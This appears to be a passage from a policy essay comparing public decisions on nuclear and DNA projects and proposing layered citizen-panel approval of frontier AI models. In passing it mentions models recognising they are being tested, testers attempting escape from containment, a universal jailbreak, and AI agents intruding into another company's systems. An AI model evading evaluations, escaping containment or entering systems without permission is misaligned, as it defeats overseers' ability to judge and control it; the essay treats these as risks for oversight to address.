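### South Australia, 2016: a waste site without a design

In May 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, predicted that storing other countries' nuclear waste would bring South Australia $100 billion in income over 120 years, according to Green Career's *Jury votes down nuclear dump*. The plan involved 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste, but the state had neither a site nor a detailed design.

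The state government began with a jury of 50, which chose which parts of the commission's report everyone should discuss. It then held more than 200 public sessions around the state and called a second jury of about 350 to say under what circumstances, if any, South Australia could take the waste. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* describes the random selection as weighted towards people who had opted in. The outlet belongs to the nuclear industry, which disliked the result, but every lottery of this kind draws on volunteers.

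The second jury met for six days over three weekends in October and November and heard more than 100 witnesses, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. If the jurors sat for seven hours a day and heard the witnesses one at a time, they could have spent about 25 minutes on each, with no time left to deliberate, whereas the Cambridge board had about two hours per witness.

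Two-thirds of the jurors rejected storing nuclear waste "under any circumstances", although the question had invited them to name conditions. Their report cited economics, safety, trust and a lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016). A better design might have met the safety objection, but no change to the design could have made the jurors trust the people who would run the site or secured the traditional owners' consent.

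The jury could only advise. The premier, Jay Weatherill, replied that the debate was not over and proposed a referendum, but a Green member of the upper house said Weatherill lacked the votes there to hold one. The opposition leader declared the plan dead within about a week of the verdict. In 2017 Weatherill conceded that there was "no foreseeable opportunity" for it, according to an article on the activist site linksunten. The same article quotes the head of the state's main business lobby, who said that "between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead". The verdict had so much influence partly because the main opposition party also opposed the plan.

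### South Korea, 2017: two partly built reactors

Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidency in 2017 after promising to halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but then left the decision to a public process. Construction was 29.5 per cent complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International. The utility suspended work in July for three months and expected the suspension alone to cost it about $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

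A government committee invited 500 randomly selected people. Of these, 478 came to an orientation day in September and 471 stayed to the end. According to Participedia, a database of public participation, they received a 70-page sourcebook with two chapters by the committee and one by each side of the dispute. The panel finished with a three-day session in mid-October. Organisers surveyed the members four times during the process.

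In the last survey, 59.5 per cent wanted to complete the reactors and 40.5 per cent wanted to cancel them. According to Jung (2017), in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, the committee's head, Kim Ji-hyung, said that support for completion had grown during the process and that many members in their twenties and thirties had changed their minds. The lead was far greater than the survey's margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, so sampling error probably did not decide the outcome. Moon accepted the result, ordered construction to resume, and asked the people who had voted for his promise to accept it too.

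In the same survey, 53.2 per cent of the panel wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power, 35.5 per cent wanted no change and 9.7 per cent wanted more, Power Magazine reported. But only 40.5 per cent voted to cancel the two reactors, so at least 12.7 per cent of the panel, or about 60 people, wanted less nuclear power and still voted to finish them. If those 60 had voted to cancel, cancellation would have won by about 251 votes to 220.

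The money already spent may explain why the panel voted to finish the reactors. The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* calls the decision a sunk-cost fallacy, and adds that members had learned from school, the media and the government for decades that nuclear energy was the future. But a partly built reactor can be worth finishing even to someone who would never have started it, just as a model can be worth releasing once its training is paid for. Stopping would also have hurt the local economy, as IDE-JETRO's *Approaches to Address Increasing Complexity of Sustainability Challenges in East Asia* (2018) notes. Anyone who wanted a gradual exit from nuclear power could consistently vote to finish these reactors and build no more. The vote totals do not separate members who reasoned this way from members who could not bear to waste the money.

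### Austria, 1978: a finished power station

Austria's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, 35 kilometres west of Vienna, was already built when the country voted on whether to start it. The governing Social Democrats supported the plant, but the opposition People's Party had dropped its support in 1977. An anti-nuclear movement had grown through marches, letters to newspapers and local meetings. The Social Democrats' own youth organisation proposed a referendum, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*.

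Voters had no shared briefing and relied on parties, campaigners and newspapers, including the tabloid *Kronen Zeitung*, which opposed the plant. During the campaign the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, hinted that he might resign if he lost, which made the vote on the plant also a vote on him. The People's Party then campaigned harder.

On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent of Austrian voters opposed starting the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, on a turnout of 64 per cent. The majority was about 30,000 out of more than three million votes. In December Parliament passed a law prohibiting the use of nuclear energy.

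Kreisky and the government that followed his nevertheless explored ways to start the plant. Its owners paid to maintain it for six years, which in effect kept open the possibility of a different decision. In March 1985 they agreed to liquidate the company and began selling the fuel rods and other parts. By then the plant had cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, including maintenance, according to Zwentendorf's *After the referendum*.

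A small majority of voters rejected Austria's Zwentendorf nuclear plant, even though nearly all the money had been spent and only the benefits remained, which should have made it the hardest project to refuse. No one can say how many of them were voting against Chancellor Kreisky, and some of his supporters may have voted for a plant they disliked out of loyalty to him.

### Finland and Switzerland: public consent first, licences later

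Finland decides early, and separately from the technical licence, whether a large nuclear facility is in the overall interest of society. This is called a "decision in principle". Posiva, a company set up by two nuclear utilities, applied in May 1999 to build a permanent underground store for spent fuel in the municipality of Eurajoki (Finnish Government, *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000*, 2001). The municipal council agreed first, the government followed in December 2000, and Parliament ratified the decision in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

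The vote came before some of the most important geological work. It cleared the way for an underground facility where Posiva would study the bedrock in the detail needed for a final design, NS Energy reported at the time. The company would still need licences to build and operate the store. Parliament's approval covered only fuel from existing power stations, so when a utility planned another reactor at Olkiluoto, Posiva needed a new decision in principle for a bigger store. Parliament granted it in 2010 by 159 votes to 35, according to Finland Abroad's *Parliament approves construction of two new nuclear power plant units*. Few of these councillors and MPs were experts in geology, but voters had elected them and could remove them.

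Switzerland may go further and ask the whole electorate about an underground store for radioactive waste. In November 2024 Nagra, the organisation responsible for the country's radioactive waste, applied for general licences for the store, at Nördlich Lägern, and for a plant to package the fuel. The application covers the project's main features, the expected radiation exposure and the store's long-term safety. According to Nagra, the authorities asked it to revise some points, and it then published the whole application online so that the public could debate it early.

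The Swiss government expects to decide in 2029, after reviewing safety, planning and environmental effects, and Parliament is expected to decide in 2030. Citizens can then call a referendum. If they do, the sites become final only when voters approve them, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Energy (2024). Construction and operating licences come later, and Nagra's timetable runs to about 2125. The order of steps is already useful evidence, but nobody yet knows whether the Swiss will vote, or how.

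### Conditions, wasted money and safety

| Place | Who decided | How far the project had gone | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Eight appointed residents advised; the elected council decided | Riskier experiments not yet begun | Seven months, from moratorium to law | Yes, with strict conditions |
| South Australia | About 350 people chosen by lottery, advising the government | No site or design | Six days over three weekends | No, by two-thirds |
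| South Korea | 471 people chosen by lottery, advising the president | 29.5 per cent built | Three months | Yes, by 59.5 per cent |
| Austria | The electorate | Finished, not switched on | One vote after a public campaign | No, by 50.47 per cent |
| Finland | Municipal council, government and Parliament | Site proposed, bedrock not fully studied | Two years | Yes, by 159 to 3 in Parliament |
| Switzerland | Government and Parliament, then possibly the electorate | Site proposed, no construction licence | About seven years planned | Open |

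Bodies that decided late were not consistently stricter or more lenient than those that decided early. Cambridge and Finland approved early and South Australia refused early, while the two late decisions went opposite ways. So few cases could hardly reveal a trend, especially when they range from a city in Massachusetts in 1977 to a national panel in Seoul forty years later.

Only the Cambridge board wrote detailed conditions. It could do so because the NIH guidelines gave it rules to tighten, and because researchers could run the same experiment with a weaker bacterium or in a stronger laboratory. Koreans and Austrians could only approve or reject nuclear plants that engineers had designed years before. Deciding early makes conditions possible but does not guarantee them. The South Australian jurors were asked under what conditions they would accept the proposal, and most rejected it under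 any conditions because they did not trust the people who would have to meet them. A developer with a record of broken promises could expect the same answer from a panel on AI, however good its containment plan.

Money already spent may have decided the Korean vote, but Austrians rejected the Zwentendorf plant when far more of the work was complete. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the money, because the Koreans had studied a sourcebook together for weeks and discussed it face to face, while the Austrians had voted after a party campaign. The Korean result does show that a panel can vote for a project that conflicts with the general policy its members prefer. A panel on frontier AI might likewise want slower development and still approve a model that already exists.

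Most of these bodies judged whether to go ahead and left specialists to judge whether the design was safe. Finnish law separates the two questions. The Cambridge board came closest to judging safety itself, since that was its only question. It did so without calculating the chance that a bacterium would escape. Its members asked which assurances rested on data, found that many did not, and added a second barrier in case the scientists were wrong. They also thought their task was too narrow. In their final report, they wrote that decisions about such risks "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment", and called for a wider debate on whether all knowledge is worth pursuing.

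The Cambridge method suits evidence that nobody can fully interpret, such as test results from a model that may have recognised it was being tested. But it has the weakness Church identified. The members tightened the safeguards against the danger the witnesses discussed, and nobody made them consider the other danger.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Cambridge and Finland took much longer over their decisions than AI companies now take to replace a model. Anthropic released two successors to Mythos 5 in less time than passed between Cambridge's moratorium and its ordinance. A Swiss citizen who reads Nagra's application in 2026 will be voting on roughly the same project in 2031, but a panel that spent half a year on a frontier model might reach its decision after the developer had withdrawn the model.

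The bodies also faced very few decisions. The Korean panel met once, for one pair of reactors, and the Austrians voted once. The Cambridge board spent 100 hours on a single question, compared with the 60 hours per model assumed in the previous section. At 100 hours each, the 13 models a year from Anthropic and OpenAI would take 25 hours a week. In Cambridge, the board helped to set general rules, a committee applied them to each experiment, and the council called the board back only when companies wanted to use the technique commercially.

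Secrecy was also a smaller obstacle than it is for frontier AI. Biologists published their methods, so Wald and other critics could assess the risk without Harvard's permission. Korean opponents of the reactors wrote their own chapter of the sourcebook, and Nagra put its whole application online. Most people who could write an opposing chapter about an unreleased frontier model either work for the developer or need its consent to see the evidence.

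A finished AI model, however, is easier to change than a finished power station. Austrians could only start Zwentendorf or leave it idle, while a panel on AI could approve a release on condition that the developer tightened its filters or admitted fewer customers. In that respect, a decision at release is more like Cambridge's than Austria's.

The nuclear cases are least useful on the question of copying, because a reactor stays where it is built. After the referendum Austria had no working reactor, and nobody could take Zwentendorf and run it in another country. The Cambridge case is closer, because bacteria multiply and the technique was already spreading. Barbara Ackerman, a councillor who backed the board's recommendations, said that scientists who could not do the research in their laboratories would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town, Dalton reported in *City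 Council Approves DNA Research*. Even so, an escape would have been an accident, and the weakened bacteria were meant to make it harmless. Model weights work just as well after a theft, and a developer may publish them on purpose.

The nuclear and Cambridge decisions were also local. People who live near a laboratory or a waste store bear much of the risk, which gives Eurajoki's council or Cambridge's residents a strong claim to be asked. *Asilomar Goes Underground* reports that the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health admitted he would sympathise with the mayor of Cambridge if the research came to his own town of Brookline. A frontier model, by contrast, could harm people anywhere, including in countries whose citizens would have no seat on the panel.

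## How could lay approval be arranged across the three points?

Several advocates of citizen decisions on AI have proposed panels that represent the whole world. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* that the members should be chosen by lottery. Patel and Wilson (2025) proposed in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a global assembly could counterbalance national rivalry. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI now wants such deliberation to be central to international AI governance. The more detailed designs differ mainly in what citizens would decide, and most do not tie the decision to a particular stage, such as a model's training or release.

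### What the proposals ask citizens to decide

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) is the proposal most concerned with timing. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang is now Taiwan's cyber ambassador. They note that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September that frontier AI development needs pacing, but each company fears that its rivals will carry on, and the governments in Washington and Beijing have the same fear. They think everyone would hold back if they could see the others doing so, which requires evaluators with access to the systems and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators whom a company engages, and who apply the company's own risk thresholds, can't reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and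 is independent of the companies and national governments. Such an assembly would matter most at the first approval point, because the pace of progress depends largely on training. It would still need evaluators to tell it what was happening inside the companies.

Seven weeks earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had proposed a three-tier consultation on what AI is for. In the first tier, the big chatbots would ask their users what they want AI to do and never to do, and would turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months. In the second, people would discuss the issues online, with AI facilitating. In the third, citizens' assemblies in every country would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text. No court could enforce the result, but Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which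 governments damage their reputations by violating.

The consultation has no approval point, but a panel with one could use the constitution as its standard. The first tier would put the companies in charge of collecting opinions about their own industry. Landemore also cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found the values of 25 frontier models were often more extreme than those of the average respondent to a survey of 88 countries.

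Kevin Frazier recommends expert juries for AI lawsuits, but in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) he proposes a randomly selected People's AI Constitution Council of 100 members with two-year terms. In this proposal, a constitution is the document that sets out the values a developer trains its model to follow. After a three-month briefing, the members would choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, would analyse the submissions but not choose among them. To win certain federal contracts, a company would have to train its model on one of the three. The Council's choice would therefore take effect during post-training, but the government would enforce it only when awarding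 those contracts.

One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* describes a Global AI Assembly, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens' assemblies would set red lines and deployment standards, a technical body would turn these into enforceable rules, and existing governments would enforce them, partly by controlling the supply of advanced chips. The assembly would set the mandate and others would carry it out, so One Project compares it to Congress, which does not approve individual military missions. Yale students designed the Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA), in which an assembly drawn by lottery acts as the legislature, a governance committee as the executive and an arbitration mechanism as the court. The assembly would recommend rules for companies on matters such as cybersecurity and personal data. In both designs, citizens deal with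 general rules, which could apply at any of the three approval points.

### Should citizens stop at general rules?

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, favours citizens' assemblies but thinks they should not decide technical cases at all. Assemblies are well suited to articulating what society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which needs speed and specialised knowledge, and the information they would need could be dangerous to share. Choosing an emergency response falls in between. Xiyue would have an assembly set limits in advance and let officials act within them.

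This argument is persuasive about incidents. When OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, nobody would have wanted to wait until 40 people could meet for a weekend. Approving a model is different, because the developer knows months ahead that it will ask for approval. The decision also depends on how much risk is acceptable, which is the kind of value question Xiyue wants citizens to answer.

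Xiyue's division has a gap, however, because values set in advance cover only the situations people foresaw, and nobody can foresee which abilities the next model will have. If a model turns out to be much better at hacking than its developer predicted, somebody has to decide whether the old limits still make sense. If the panel has already disbanded, the experts will make that value judgment by default.

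### Four arrangements

A panel could approve models only before training, only at release, or only when access expands. A fourth arrangement would keep most of Xiyue's division and fill the gap. Before a large training run, the panel would decide what the developer must show before training the model, using it internally, releasing it and widening access. Independent experts paid by a public body would certify at each step that the developer had met these conditions. The panel would return only if one of the triggers it had set at the start occurred. This layered arrangement resembles the Finnish sequence, in which politicians first agree to a facility in principle and specialists license it later.

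| | Before training only | At release only | At expansions only | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the panel judges | The plan and the developer's record | Tests on a finished model | The record of use | The plan, then any surprise that sets off a trigger |
| Harm the panel cannot prevent | Harm from a model worse than forecast | Harm from internal use, theft or escape | Harm up to and including first release | Harm that the experts miss and no trigger covers |
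| Cost of refusing | Delay and idle chips | The whole cost of training | Lost growth, and customers left waiting | Low at the start, higher at a recall |
| Panel's time per model | One long session | One long session | Many short sessions | One long session, sometimes a short one |
| Who can mislead the panel most easily | The developer, in describing its plan | Whoever ran the tests | The developer, which holds the usage data | Whoever decides that a trigger has occurred |

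If a panel could vote only before training, its approval would also cover release and wider access, so cautious members would have reason to refuse more often than the danger warrants. A developer could avoid a panel that votes only on expansions by releasing the model to everyone at once, as Anthropic nearly did with Fable 5. That arrangement works only if the law also limits the size of a first release.

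How well the layered arrangement works depends on its triggers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a panel oversees 13 models a year and would want to review three of them again. If the triggers catch 80 per cent of those three and go off needlessly for 20 per cent of the other ten, the panel returns 2.4 + 2 = 4.4 times a year and misses 0.6 models, or about one every 20 months. More sensitive triggers would miss fewer models but recall the panel more often. If the panel spent four days on each of four large training runs and two on each of four recalls, it would sit for 24 days a year, compared with more than 100 if it approved every model.

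### One model under the layered arrangement

The table follows an imagined model, with invented dates and numbers, through events that resemble those of 2026. The panel has decided that one harmful model would be as bad as losing the benefits of 50 safe ones. Under the earlier formula for acceptable risk, the panel's limit on the chance of serious harm is therefore 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

| Date | What happens | Who decides |
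|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | The developer files a plan for a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, to start on 3 April | The public body checks that the file is complete |
| 12–13 and 26–27 February | The panel hears the developer, its critics and security testers, then sets conditions and triggers | The panel |
| 31 March | Outside testers report that two weeks of attempts to break out of the developer's containment have failed | The experts certify, and training starts on 3 April |
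| 17 July | In post-training the model completes 60 per cent of a set of hacking tests, and the developer had forecast at most 35 per cent | A trigger occurs: the developer halts the run and the public body recalls the panel |
| 29–30 July | The panel lets training resume but keeps the hacking abilities out of the first release | The panel |
| 1 September | Training ends and internal use begins, but staff may not use the model to develop its successor until 31 October | The experts check the usage logs |
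| 10 November | Two teams put the chance of serious harm at 0.7 and 1.4 per cent, and the developer releases the model to 200 organisations | The experts certify |
| 22 January 2029 | A researcher publishes a universal jailbreak | An official suspends access for up to 14 days |
| 3 February 2029 | The panel reviews the suspension and the developer's repair | The panel |

The members sit for seven days over 13 months. The recall in July holds up training for two weeks, as long as OpenAI's own pause in August 2026. The 12 weeks between filing and the start of training would not delay the developer if it filed while still preparing the run.

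The other arrangements would have handled this model worse. A panel that met only before training would never have heard about the hacking tests. One that met only at release would have heard about them in November, after the developer had paid for the model and used it for two months. A panel that judged only expansions of access would not have met until the developer wanted more than 200 customers.

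The 10 November entry is the weakest in the table. No team can estimate a chance of serious harm to within a fraction of a per cent, and both teams could be wrong for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it was being tested. The panel could partly guard against this with a written rule that it will decide which team to believe if one estimate is above 2 per cent and the other below. The rule would not help if the teams agreed and were both wrong.

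### Who brings the case

The developer would file for the first approval because it wants to train, but it has much less reason to report a change that would trigger another review. In Frazier's design, CAISI can reconvene the Council when capabilities change, so an outsider decides whether to hold another review. But CAISI is a government body, and an administration that dislikes binding rules could choose never to reconvene the Council. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to address AI guardrails.

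It would be safer to let several parties call the panel, including the certifying experts, the public body and any third of the panel's own members. The public could also call it by petition, perhaps with the 100,000 signatures that Frazier would require for a public submission. Opponents of AI would probably petition often, so the panel would need a quick way to dismiss a call, such as an online vote after an hour's briefing.

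Whoever calls the panel should not have sole control of its question. The public body could draft the question, and the developer and an advocate against approval could comment on it. Refusal should always be a possible answer. Otherwise, the members would be in the same position as the Brussels jury, whose organisers had assumed that the technology would be introduced.

### What happens when the panel is late

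Panels fall behind because members get ill, documents arrive late and witnesses cancel, so the law has to settle in advance whether a missed deadline counts as approval or refusal. American drug regulation uses both defaults. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it.

The better default depends on how much harm could happen before the panel catches up. Take the benefit of 10 and harm of 200 from the worked example, spread the benefit over a year, and suppose a 2 per cent chance that the model is harmful and a panel that is three weeks late. If silence means no, the public loses three weeks of benefit from a model that is probably safe:

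0.98 × 10 × 3/52 ≈ 0.57

If silence means yes, the expected loss is

0.02 × 200 × s = 4s

where s is the share of the harm that happens in those three weeks. Silence should therefore mean yes if s is below about 14 per cent, and no if it is higher. For a modest increase in customers on the developer's own servers, s is probably small. For published weights it is 100 per cent, because nobody can take them back. Silence should also mean no before a training run, where the main fear is of harm that a later refusal could not stop.

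If approval is automatic when the panel misses its deadline, a developer gains by sending 3,000 pages on the last day. The clock should start only when the public body accepts the file as complete, and restart if the developer adds important evidence. If refusal is automatic instead, a hostile government can stop every model by cutting the panel's budget. To prevent this, a court could have the power to order a decision within, say, 21 days.

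### Expiry and override

In Frazier's design, each set of constitutions lasts two years, and the next Council may keep, amend or replace it. Model approvals should be shorter, because attackers learn and other models change. An approval to train could lapse if the run did not start within six months, since the developer's security and record might have changed by then. An approval to release could last a year and cover only the named model, unlike the approvals in Anthropic's verification programme.

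If access ended the day an approval expired, a missed meeting would make hospitals and companies lose the model overnight, as Fable 5's customers did in June. Instead, existing customers could keep the model for 90 days after expiry, during which the developer could not add users, tools or autonomy. The developer would still have a strong reason to apply in time. The panel could also renew all of one company's models in a single session, so that a second year of approvals would not double its work.

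Overriding the panel to stop a model is much less dangerous than overriding it to let one go ahead. An official should be able to suspend any model at once, within limits set by the panel, but have to justify the suspension to its members afterwards. This is Xiyue's arrangement for emergencies. To release a model that the panel has refused, a minister should have to publish reasons and win a vote in the legislature. Voters could then see how often ministers did this. If ministers overrode most refusals, the panel would in practice be only advisory.

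Governments will press hardest for an override on grounds of national security. One Project would leave individual classified operations to the technical body. A broad defence exemption would greatly weaken the panels' authority, since the armed forces might want exactly the models that a panel had refused. The official who holds the override should at least come from a department that does not use the model, to avoid the conflict of interest that the White House had over Mythos.

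### Rivals who will not wait

The most common objection is that a country which slows its own developers gives the lead to others. Amodei accepts part of this. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), he writes that companies in democratic countries can slow only as far as America's lead over China allows. President Trump rejects a slowdown. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his reason as "whoever wins AI, wins".

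Landemore and Tang reply that the race is a stag hunt, a problem that game theorists take from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, and each is tempted to leave for a hare. Suppose that two countries each get 4 if both pace themselves and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p does better by holding back too if

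4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which means that p must be above two-thirds. Verification can raise p, so on these numbers it can end the race.

The argument depends on racing alone being worth 3. If it is worth 5, more than a shared slowdown, the right-hand side becomes 5p + 2(1 − p). Racing is then better however much a country trusts its rival, so a trusted witness changes nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Trump's remark fits it well. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because an unsafe race might ruin everyone, including the leader. Evidence about the danger could therefore change the payoffs, and a panel could provide some of that evidence by publishing what it had learned.

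One Project argues that a framework can work without China if the democratic states that control the supply of advanced chips cooperate. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). That lead leaves some room for delay, though stolen weights or better algorithms could shrink it quickly.

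The length of the delay matters more than the principle. A developer that released six models a year and lost two weeks on each would lose 12 weeks. If only one model in three set off a trigger, as in the calculation above, it would lose about four weeks, which is less than Anthropic itself delayed a single model in November.

### Developers who might move

Companies could also avoid a panel by training elsewhere. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) counters that biotechnology firms settled in Cambridge because the city's rules were clear. But the firms also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules may not have been the main attraction.

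The risk that companies will relocate to avoid a rule depends on the approval point. A rule on release or wider access can apply to any company that sells in the country, wherever it trained the model, so moving the data centre would not help. A rule on training can be enforced only where the chips or the company are. Three-quarters of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, so an American rule would be hard to avoid for now, but a small country that adopted one alone might lose its data centres. It could instead require companies to have their training approved, wherever it takes place, before they sell there.

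### American constitutional law

The United States Constitution lets only the president, the courts and the heads of departments appoint officials who exercise significant federal authority, some of them with the Senate's consent. A lottery alone therefore could not appoint such officials, but the Secretary of Commerce could formally appoint the people it selected. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), however, the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by the Secretary could not take final decisions that no Senate-confirmed official could review. A standing federal panel would probably need a Senate-confirmed official who could review its decisions, so an override by Congress alone might not be enough. These rules do not bind the states, so California could create a panel more easily than Congress could.

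Freedom of speech is another difficulty. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a system that required a censor's approval for every film shown in cinemas. It held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and either decide quickly or go to court. Judges have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court treated encryption source code as speech, though it later withdrew the ruling. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Published weights resemble source code more than a training run does. Treating a panel's silence as refusal is the safest default for weights, but it is therefore also the default most likely to fail in court.

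Frazier's proposal avoids much of this because the government would set terms for its own purchases and require no licence. But purchasing power also has dangers. One Project points out that the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove safety guardrails.

A public panel may have one legal advantage over the companies' own efforts to slow down. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* raises the possibility that antitrust law would prevent competitors from agreeing among themselves to do so. They would not need such an agreement if Congress imposed the limits.

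### Panels that refuse too much

Lay bodies have a mixed record, with approvals in Cambridge and South Korea and a refusal in South Australia. Developers might nonetheless conclude from opinion polls that a representative panel would refuse nearly everything. In five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

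One Project adds that an assembly can produce policy in weeks, faster than most legislatures. That is plausible for an existing panel but optimistic for a new one, which needs months of preparation. One Project also cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which 66 per cent of Americans supported citizen panels "helping set AI rules", but those people may not support giving panels a veto over products they use every day.

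The law could protect developers from narrow or erratic refusals by requiring a three-fifths majority to refuse. South Australia's two-thirds vote to refuse would have met that threshold, but Austria's 50.47 per cent would not. However, a model could then go ahead even if 55 per cent of an informed panel opposed it, which few people would call public consent. A lower threshold for refusing training runs and the publication of weights, where mistakes are hardest to correct, would limit this problem.

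### Panels that approve what others have decided

The opposite fear is that a panel would make choices companies had already made look publicly approved, which Frazier calls "participation washing". Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, but the experiment failed because too few took part. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams to test ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew up principles for a model from the views of about 1,000 Americans, and the resulting model was less biased in some areas. But a small internal team, with a few outside experts and input from the model, wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026.

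Each of these companies could ignore what it heard, but a panel whose refusal has legal force would be harder to ignore. Changes to a developer's plans, such as added conditions that the company had opposed, would be better evidence of the panel's influence than refusals, since a panel might approve every model because every model deserved it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the broader criticism that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on lotteries and deliberation, and should give more attention to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. A trade union or patients' group, for example, can keep raising a complaint years after a panel has disbanded. Such groups could give evidence to a panel, petition for its recall and publicise any breach of its conditions by a developer.

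The layered arrangement makes it especially easy to misuse the panel's name. In the imagined case, the members never voted on the 10 November release, yet the developer could advertise the model as approved by citizens. Each certificate would have to state which decisions the panel made and which the experts made without it.
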